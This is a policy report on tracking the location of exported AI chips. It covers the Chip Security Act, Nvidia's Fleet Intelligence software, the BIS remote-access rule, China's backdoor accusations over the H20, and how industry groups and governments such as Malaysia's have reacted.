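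CSET concluded that a system for checking chips' locations could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would help export control officers mainly by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But CSET found significant shortcomings that limit the net value of location checks, and thought these shortcomings had received too little attention.

Unanswered pings can give inspectors a useful lead. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers have taken 20 of 10,000 exported GPUs and these no longer respond, while another 200 don't respond because they are broken, in storage or offline. An inspector who picks any exported GPU at random has a 1 in 500 chance of choosing a smuggled one. Picking only from those that don't respond raises the chance to 1 in 11, which is about 45 times higher, although ten out of 11 of these GPUs were not smuggled.

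A ping is useful only if someone knows where the GPU is supposed to be. A server may pass from its manufacturer to a distributor in one country and a neocloud in another. If each company kept its own records, a GPU could disappear between two of them without either noticing. CSET therefore wanted one body to know the intended location of every chip, even after several sales, and to report any chip found elsewhere. This role could go to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, to the chip designers or to trusted third parties.

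CSET also recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company has such a conflict because it earns money from sales that the checks might stop. CSET said regulators should let companies choose their method at first, then decide after a test period whether to require a particular one.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The latest published text of the Chip Security Act would not necessarily make any chip report its location, although supporters usually describe the act as a bill to track chips. The stricter version that senators introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered.

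The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from that July, extended the deadline to a year. It also replaced the original bill's requirement that manufacturers build security mechanisms into the chip with a requirement for mechanisms that "secure" it, which left room for checks outside the chip.

The bill's House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a longer version for the defence bill in June 2026. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of these:

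- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips;
- periodic attestations from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- another method that the department finds convincing.

"Attestation" here has its ordinary legal sense of an assurance given by a company, so the chip doesn't have to sign anything cryptographically. An American company could give that assurance only if it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal.

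The department could also set different rules for different regions and companies. A large American cloud provider might only have to vouch for its data centre in Malaysia, while a nearby Malaysian neocloud might have to accept pings or inspections.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the version that a House committee approved in March, Rehman (2026) pointed out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training but is right about the wording, and Huizenga's June text still uses the word. The department could fix this by writing regulations that require audits at short notice.

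If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, its deadlines would fall on these dates:

| Time allowed | Deadline | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and begin requiring mechanisms |
| Two years | 31 December 2028 | Report on possible stronger mechanisms, then again each year for three years |

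The department could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing an assessment, so some might not apply until the end of 2030 or later. It could also waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The main requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. A GPU that a Malaysian company installed in 2025 would not need a mechanism while it stayed where it was. But the department would gain the power to verify the ownership and location of chips already exported. It could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require anyone from the chip's designer to its distributor to supply this information.

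The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. They would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

Clauses in Huizenga's text prevent anyone from reading the Act as an order for the department to require a kill switch, a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But the clauses don't forbid the department to use powers it has under other laws to require such features.

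The bill's privacy terms mainly concern business secrets. The department would have to consult privacy experts and explain how its rules could work in countries with laws on data privacy or on keeping data within their borders. It would also have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity when considering stronger mechanisms. The bill applies existing export law to the new records, and that law keeps much of what companies submit from public release. But the bill doesn't limit how long the department may keep the location records or which other agencies may use them.

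#### Would gaming cards need a check?

Huizenga's text of the Act covers chips in certain export control categories, but only those designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not apply to ordinary consumer graphics cards. It also excludes central processors and most network switch chips, and its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

Export licensing has not always treated gaming and data-centre products differently. When the US government tightened its rules in 2023, Nvidia said they would affect the RTX 4090, a gaming card, along with data-centre products such as the H100 and L40, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). The RTX 4090 and the L40 use the same chip design. Under the Act, an exported L40 could need a security mechanism while an RTX 4090 would not, because Nvidia sells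 the two for different purposes.

#### Cost and status in December 2026

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that the bill would cost companies less than the legal threshold for an expensive mandate, a little over $200 million in a year. CBO (2026) listed audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The actual cost would depend heavily on which the department chose.

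Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that it could meet the bill's requirements. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, so the only evidence is Foster's recollection.

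The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The full House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for the defence bill, and negotiators expected to publish a final text in December.

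On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills to the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called them restrictions on sales to China but did not name them. Scott's support improves the bill's chances, though lawmakers could still change it or leave it out.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

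Nvidia developed a GPU location-reporting tool without waiting for Congress to act. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software that data-centre operators could choose to install, mainly to find faults and save energy. Nvidia said the software could not change a GPU's settings and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The tool, called Fleet Intelligence, is consistent with that statement because it reports through software on the server.

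The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers could check what it collects. The list is long:

| Type of data | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | GPU UUID and serial number, machine UUID, network hardware address | Which GPUs a company has, and when one moves to another server |
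| Network address | Public and private IP addresses | Roughly where the server connects to the internet |
| Software | Operating system, driver and firmware versions | Whether a server needs updates |
| Use | Time spent busy, memory in use, power drawn | How much work the GPUs are doing |
| Health | Temperatures, memory errors, faulty connections | Which parts may soon fail |

Nvidia gives an engineering reason for each item. The list doesn't include the content of customers' work, such as AI models or training data, but usage figures are still commercially sensitive. If a neocloud's 5,000 GPUs are busy only 30 per cent of the time, Nvidia can infer that the neocloud has few customers and may not buy more chips soon.

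The list includes no reply times, so the documented data would not support the timed check that CSET preferred, though Nvidia may have another way to verify location. The only item that bears directly on location is the public IP address, which shows where a server's traffic reaches the internet. That may not be where the server is. Customers can also group servers by place, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, and in later versions the agent manages the groups.

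#### Which GPUs can prove their identity

Fleet Intelligence also checks that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but this check doesn't show where the GPU is. Once a day, or when the customer asks, the agent obtains signed measurements from the GPU, and Nvidia's attestation service compares them with its own reference values.

This attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips from the previous generation, Hopper, such as the H100, but can't attest them. Nvidia later added monitoring for some older GPUs, such as the A100 and L40.

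If a neocloud has 6,000 Hopper GPUs and 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, Fleet Intelligence can list the serial numbers of all 10,000 but check signatures only from the Blackwell GPUs. For the Hopper GPUs, Nvidia has to trust software on servers that the neocloud controls. Schneier criticised Intel for the same weakness in 1999, and it is more serious here because a smuggler has a strong motive to lie.

#### The requirement for neoclouds

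On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had presented as optional about a year earlier. It described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. By then, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that GPUs are still there.

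Several groups can see the data. The customer sees its own fleet, and Nvidia runs the service that stores the records, for 365 days by default. A cloud provider can see some alerts about its tenant's machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reported that the records are used in BIS audits.

Nvidia has not explained whether BIS would get direct access or would have to ask each neocloud for a report. A system of requested reports would be easy to set up, because customers can already download an inventory digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature would not show that every serial number in the report was correct.

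Nvidia also did not say when the requirement would start, which companies count as neoclouds, whether it covers GPUs they already own, or how it would treat older GPUs that Fleet Intelligence can't attest. It did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Nvidia could stop selling to that company, but might find this harder with a large customer.

### The remote-access rule

In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from using data centres elsewhere to get round limits on chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to supply advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing such companies with computing power above a threshold equal to about 760 H100s. They have also needed one for most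 sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

A location check can help BIS find out whether a GPU is still in Malaysia, but it can't show whether a Chinese company is renting that GPU over the internet. Enforcing the limit on remote access will therefore also require information about a data centre's customers.

### Answers to the five questions

The questions people raised about the Pentium III serial number and the TPM have clearer answers for AI chips, though some of those answers depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

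1. **Who can read the identity?** Software on the server can read a GPU's UUID and serial number, and Fleet Intelligence passes them to Nvidia. A website can't read them simply because someone uses an AI service running on the GPU. If the Act passes, BIS could keep a record of every covered chip abroad.
2. **Can someone forge it?** An operator can alter what its own software reports, including a serial number. A signature is much harder to forge, but Fleet Intelligence gets one only from Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. A false location is easier to report when the evidence is an IP address than when a landmark times a signed reply.
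3. **Does every reader see the same value?** Yes, and an export check needs this, because an official has to match the GPU to a sales record. Direct anonymous attestation would hide the very fact that BIS wants to know. As with Intel's per-machine certificates for servers, the records are about companies' equipment more than individual people.
4. **Who can switch it off, and at what cost?** A data centre's staff can remove the Fleet Intelligence agent. A non-US neocloud that did so would break Nvidia's requirement, with consequences that Nvidia has not specified. Under the Act, a company could have to report to BIS if it switched off a check and did not restore it within a reasonable time.
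5. **Who decided that it should exist?** Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, one day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over chips reaching China. Congress would decide on the Act, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanisms after consulting industry and the public. The foreign companies that own the chips could comment, but neither they nor their governments would have a vote.

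## How buyers, advocates and governments have reacted to AI chip tracking

China's government objected to tracking in AI chips before any American rule required it, and American chip companies have opposed a mandate since 2025. Buyers in Southeast Asia have complained mainly about export licences and delays. Malaysia's government wants more information about who owns the chips there. The privacy groups that led the campaign against Intel in 1999 have played almost no visible part in this debate.

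Buyers, advocates and governments have all made statements about AI chip tracking, but it's hard to find a change in purchasing that tracking alone explains. For example, Chinese orders for one Nvidia chip almost disappeared in 2025, when American export limits and Chinese industrial policy were also discouraging them.

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the chip.

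According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the Chinese regulator gave two reasons for its request. It said that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature".

Neither ground is evidence about the H20. The lawmakers wanted to add tracking in the future, and CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, pointed to the bill Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May. The experts' reported remark was about what Nvidia was able to build. The regulator did not describe any test of an H20 or any suspicious code, and asked Nvidia to supply the evidence. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) nevertheless summarised the regulator as saying that the chip already had built-in tracking and shutdown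 technologies.

The remark about experts may come from an American argument for tracking. In May 2025 Bill Foster, the congressman who later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster was trying to show that a check would be easy to add, but a Chinese official could read his words as an admission that the chips already reported their location. Foster also planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The fear of remote shutdown therefore had some basis in an American lawmaker's plans, though nothing found in an H20 supported it.

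A chip can sign messages without being a tracking device. In a timed location check, the server's software has to pass the landmark's challenge to the GPU and send back the reply. The operator of a Chinese data centre can block the connection or refuse to run the software, and the check then gives no information about the chip's location. A backdoor, by contrast, would have to work without the operator's cooperation.

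Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia could not easily prove this, because buyers cannot inspect every circuit in a GPU, just as they cannot in a foreign TPM.

The accusation drew much more public interest in China than the TPM had. The H20 story was "blowing up all over Chinese social media", according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

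### Chinese purchases after the summons

The summons did not ban the H20, but in August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

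Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the United States blocked sales. In the quarter that ended in October, when it could sell them again under licence, it sold about $50 million. Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the drop.

Fear of tracking probably explains only a small part of this fall. The timing of the summons is ambiguous. The regulator waited until the United States reopened sales, which could mean that it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers from a returning competitor. But Cotton introduced the tracking bill while sales were blocked, so the regulator may have waited because there were no new H20s to worry about.

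China's other decisions show a preference for domestic chips that predates Cotton's bill. Its 2023 list of approved government processors, issued more than a year before the bill, was entirely Chinese. The advice against the RTX Pro 6000D extended that preference to another product. American policy gave buyers a further reason to look elsewhere, because the H20 was deliberately weaker than Nvidia's best chips and Washington had just shown that it could stop sales at short notice. A company planning a data centre for the next five years might choose a Chinese supplier for that reason alone, even if it was certain that the H20 had no backdoor.

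The tracking bill gave Chinese officials a good public argument, and some of them may have believed it. But withdrawing the bill would probably not have restored the orders.

Many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell them the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of AI chips to China (Perlo 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). The following month John Moolenaar, a strong critic of China who chairs the House committee on the country, told a hearing that Chinese companies were buying what they legally could and stealing the rest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*), but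 on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Chinese internet companies have also spent the past two years building data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Yicai's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Companies that seriously feared a hidden off switch would probably not go to so much trouble to use American chips. So in late 2026 the Chinese government was much warier of Nvidia than many Chinese companies were. Washington still partly determined how many chips those companies could legally buy. On 30 November Nvidia said that Congress and the administration should decide which chips could go to "countries of concern", and in what quantities.

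### Nvidia's appeal to the Clipper chip

A week after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post in English and Chinese. He answered both the Chinese officials who alleged that Nvidia's chips had such controls and the American policymakers who wanted to add them.

Reber mainly argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. If a government can use it to switch off every GPU, so can a hacker who steals the government's access. He noted that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use Nvidia GPUs. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

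For a historical example, Reber chose the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in. It worked roughly like this:

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a secret key. Two government agencies each kept half of a copy of the key.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new key for that call.
3. The chip encrypted the call's key with its own secret key and sent the result down the line with its serial number.
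4. Police with legal authority could record the call, use the serial number to request both halves of the chip's key, and decrypt the conversation.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in step 3. The receiving chip checked that the information for the police was present by using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random data until some of it passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not decrypt it. The government's plan failed within a few years.

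Reber wrote that Clipper's flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with it, but left out who gained from the best-known flaw. Blaze's attack helped the chip's owners escape surveillance, not criminals listen to other people's calls. For AI chips, this supports a different warning from Reber's, that the people a check is meant to catch will look for ways round it.

Clipper's store of secret keys is a better comparison for Reber's purpose. Anyone who stole both halves of a key could decrypt that telephone's calls, just as anyone who stole the key to a kill switch could stop other people's GPUs. A location check, by contrast, does not require a copy of any key that protects the customer's data. Hackers who broke into the checker's records might learn where a company's GPUs were. That would be a serious leak, but it would not stop the GPUs from working.

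The difference between reporting a chip's location and disabling the chip also matters when a check makes a mistake. Suppose a neocloud has 8,000 GPUs and a location check wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them each day. If the check only reports locations, someone has to look into eight false alarms a day. If it also disables chips, eight working GPUs shut down each day. This could disrupt far more than eight GPUs' work, because companies often train one AI model on thousands of GPUs at once, and losing one can interrupt the whole job.

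Some policymakers had compared chip controls to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber replied that those features are optional and that the user controls them. He supported monitoring software that customers used with their knowledge and consent. Four months later Nvidia announced software of this kind and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

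Nvidia's position became harder to defend in November 2026, when it decided to require its Fleet Intelligence software, previously optional, for neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips may have little choice but to consent. The requirement doesn't contradict Reber's promise about backdoors, since customers install the software themselves and can read the agent's code.

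### The industry's objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, came out against the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He said that rushing to require them could weaken global trust in American chips.

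This objection covers only "on-chip" mechanisms, so it applies well to the original Senate bill but not to Huizenga's text, which lets companies use audits instead. Audits are clearly feasible, although auditing thousands of sites would be expensive.

The most detailed replies come from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that campaigns for the Act, and from six companies that wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026. The table lists the main objections alongside their replies.

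| Objection | Supporters' reply | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested location checks on a global scale | Prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, and companies can't test a system worldwide before they deploy it | How the checks would perform against determined smugglers |
| Some data centres have no internet connection | The Act also allows on-site audits | Whether there would be enough inspectors |
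| Foreign customers would trust American chips less | Proof of location would bring faster export approvals and larger sales | Whether buyers would see tracking as a reassurance or a threat |
| New controls would give hackers a way in | The Act does not require kill switches, and a location check only reports | Whether later laws would add ways to disable chips |

The six companies specialise in tracking sensitive shipments and would probably gain business from the Act, so their prediction of higher sales deserves as much suspicion as the SIA's prediction of lost trust. One of them, GeoComply, already checks users' locations for Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC.

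A little evidence supports each prediction. China's regulator cited the tracking proposals when it questioned Nvidia, as the SIA might have expected. But a reseller with customers in Malaysia has said it would gladly use Nvidia's tracking tool if this helped get chips approved. The effect on sales may depend on whether the customer's government is trying to replace American chips or obtain more of them.

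DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* proposes that Congress give BIS more money and staff instead of requiring companies to track chips. More staff would help, but they wouldn't really replace tracking, because even twice as many inspectors would still have to decide which data centres to visit. CSET expected location checks to be useful mainly for producing leads, which BIS needs staff to follow up.

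#### Foster's account of private talks

In November 2026, MIT Technology Review published Foster's claim that Nvidia had privately called the Act's measures feasible. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

The account is plausible. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nvidia had already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia had also released Fleet Intelligence months before Foster spoke. But the remark does not show that the SIA was dishonest in March. Nvidia could believe that software checks were feasible and still agree with the SIA that new mechanisms inside the chip might not be. It might also be able to build a check, but not one that smugglers couldn't defeat. Foster did not ask the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting such checks voluntarily. Their answer might have shown whether the reason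 was cost, customers' reactions or something else.

Foster also said he planned stricter legislation for the new year, which would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. That gives Reber's warning more weight, because Foster's 2025 plan was for chips that would not start without proper authorisation. Such a chip could stop working if its owner lost a licence or the licensing system failed. The government could instead enforce a licence requirement by fining unlicensed operators, without disabling their chips.

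Supporters can answer that Congress would have to pass such a law separately. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research group CSIS, found that a draft of the Act avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed more invasive measures until after a feasibility study. This is a good defence of the Act itself, but it is less reassuring to a foreign customer who will own the chips for years and can't vote in American elections.

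#### Why Nvidia changed course

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg described Nvidia's November measures as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia had not publicly accepted any new argument about tracking, but it was under heavy pressure. Congress was investigating how its chips had reached China, and Huang had resigned for 11 days that month after reports of a relationship with someone US officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence.

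A voluntary programme also benefits Nvidia by letting it choose the software, keep the data on its own service and decide which customers to include. Intel tried something similar in January 1999 to satisfy people who wanted less identification, changing the serial number's default setting within hours of the boycott's start. Nvidia, however, is trying to satisfy lawmakers who want more identification.

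### Buyers wait for chips

Nvidia began pressuring cloud companies in Southeast Asia before its 30 November announcement. They had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited a Bloomberg report in early November. This condition was milder than the later one, because a company could presumably still buy GPUs without being an official partner.

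International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller that opened a regional hub in Malaysia in 2026, was more worried about the new export licences than about tracking. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules could vilify a whole region. But he said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get GPUs.

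Rudometkin was proposing that his customers accept tracking in return for chips. His proposal is limited evidence of acceptance, because he spoke on the day of Nvidia's announcement, before anyone knew the detailed terms, and his company sells computers to the businesses that Nvidia would monitor. A neocloud that had to send Nvidia its usage figures every day might be less willing.

Purchases in the region were already falling for other reasons. Nvidia reportedly had Dell, Supermicro and other server makers suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Yicai described the suspension as temporary. It followed the new American licensing rule, so purchases fell because Nvidia had halted deliveries rather than because customers refused to buy.

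Banks had become cautious even earlier. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres were on hold. That was six days before the licensing rule took effect and 17 days before Nvidia announced its tracking requirement. If Malaysian orders are low in early 2027, the licences, the smuggling investigation and the lack of finance will be more likely causes than Fleet Intelligence.

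Neoclouds in Europe and India should show more clearly how buyers react to Nvidia's requirement, because they face it but not the licensing rule for Southeast Asia. But as of early December the requirement had no start date or stated penalty, so they had little to refuse or bargain over.

Buyers would not find it easy to change supplier. A neocloud could avoid Fleet Intelligence by buying from AMD, but AMD is also American, and the Chip Security Act would cover its data-centre chips too. Huawei sells Chinese alternatives, but the US government warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend AI chips could break American export rules.

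Buyers in the Gulf had already accepted another kind of supervision. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both wanted the chips enough to accept strict security and reporting requirements, but a wealthy company negotiating directly with the US government has much more bargaining power than a small neocloud with a standard Nvidia contract.

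### Malaysia asks for the records

Malaysia has reacted very differently from China. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has complained that his government does not have enough information about the chips in the country.

Malaysia had tightened its own controls in July 2025, when it began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. In November 2026, as allegations of smuggling spread, it took several further steps:

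- On 12 November Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).
- On 18 November he said that Malaysia was seeking clarification of the new American restrictions. The government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported.
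- The next day a deputy minister announced a review of AI chip shipments, with help from customs and enforcement agencies, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

By 1 December, Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Johari told parliament that officials could not properly enforce the new rules because they did not have records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

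Johari was talking about export rules and gave no opinion on Fleet Intelligence, but his request exposes a gap in the tracking plans. A neocloud in Johor could see its GPUs on its dashboard, Nvidia would hold the data, and BIS could use the records in an audit. Malaysia's government, which can send police or customs officers to the building, would have no guaranteed access to any of this information.

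If Malaysia passes its own monitoring law, the neocloud may have to report the same GPUs to two governments. Malaysian authorities could then check the American figures instead of relying on them. The company would have more paperwork, and officials in both countries would know how busy its data centre is.

Singapore has also needed better information about where chips go. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that might have contained Nvidia chips. Its law minister said the servers had gone to Malaysia, but that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. A working location check could have helped answer that question if the servers were online and nobody had tampered with the check.

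The European Union has treated security conditions as part of a trade agreement. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement did not mention location checks, so it doesn't commit European governments to accepting them, but it differs sharply from the German government's insistence on owner control in 2012. India's government appears to have taken no prominent public position on tracking.

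None of these governments has reacted as China did. They want to obtain American chips or keep their data-centre industries growing, and rejecting American conditions would put both at risk. They may therefore be silent about tracking more because they need the chips than because they approve of the checks.

### Why privacy groups have been quiet

EPIC and CDT led much of the opposition to Intel's serial number, and the EFF later criticized trusted computing. None of the three appears to have campaigned prominently for or against the Chip Security Act. Most of the debate has been among chip companies, trade associations, research groups and AI safety advocates.

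Lack of time doesn't explain this. Senators introduced the Act in May 2025, about 19 months before Congress was due to settle the defence bill. In 1999 EPIC and its partners organised a boycott within five days of Intel's announcement.

The Act has provoked no campaign like the one in 1999, most likely because companies own most of the chips it covers, so it has little direct effect on individuals. Intel's serial number for server processors provoked no such campaign either. But Google's 2023 proposal for websites drew objections quickly because it would have affected ordinary people's browsers.

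Privacy groups may also be reluctant to help Nvidia. The company has borrowed some of their arguments, including the Clipper Chip example, which EPIC's lawyers fought in the 1990s. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling as many chips as possible, and opponents of the Act can easily look indifferent to smuggling. This explanation is more speculative, since the groups have not given it.

Their traditional concerns apply more directly to the remote-access rule of November 2026, because enforcing it requires information about a cloud company's customers. Most of those customers are businesses, but some are small research groups or individuals who rent a few GPUs. If cloud companies demanded identity documents from all of them, they would be collecting personal information about people who own no AI chips.
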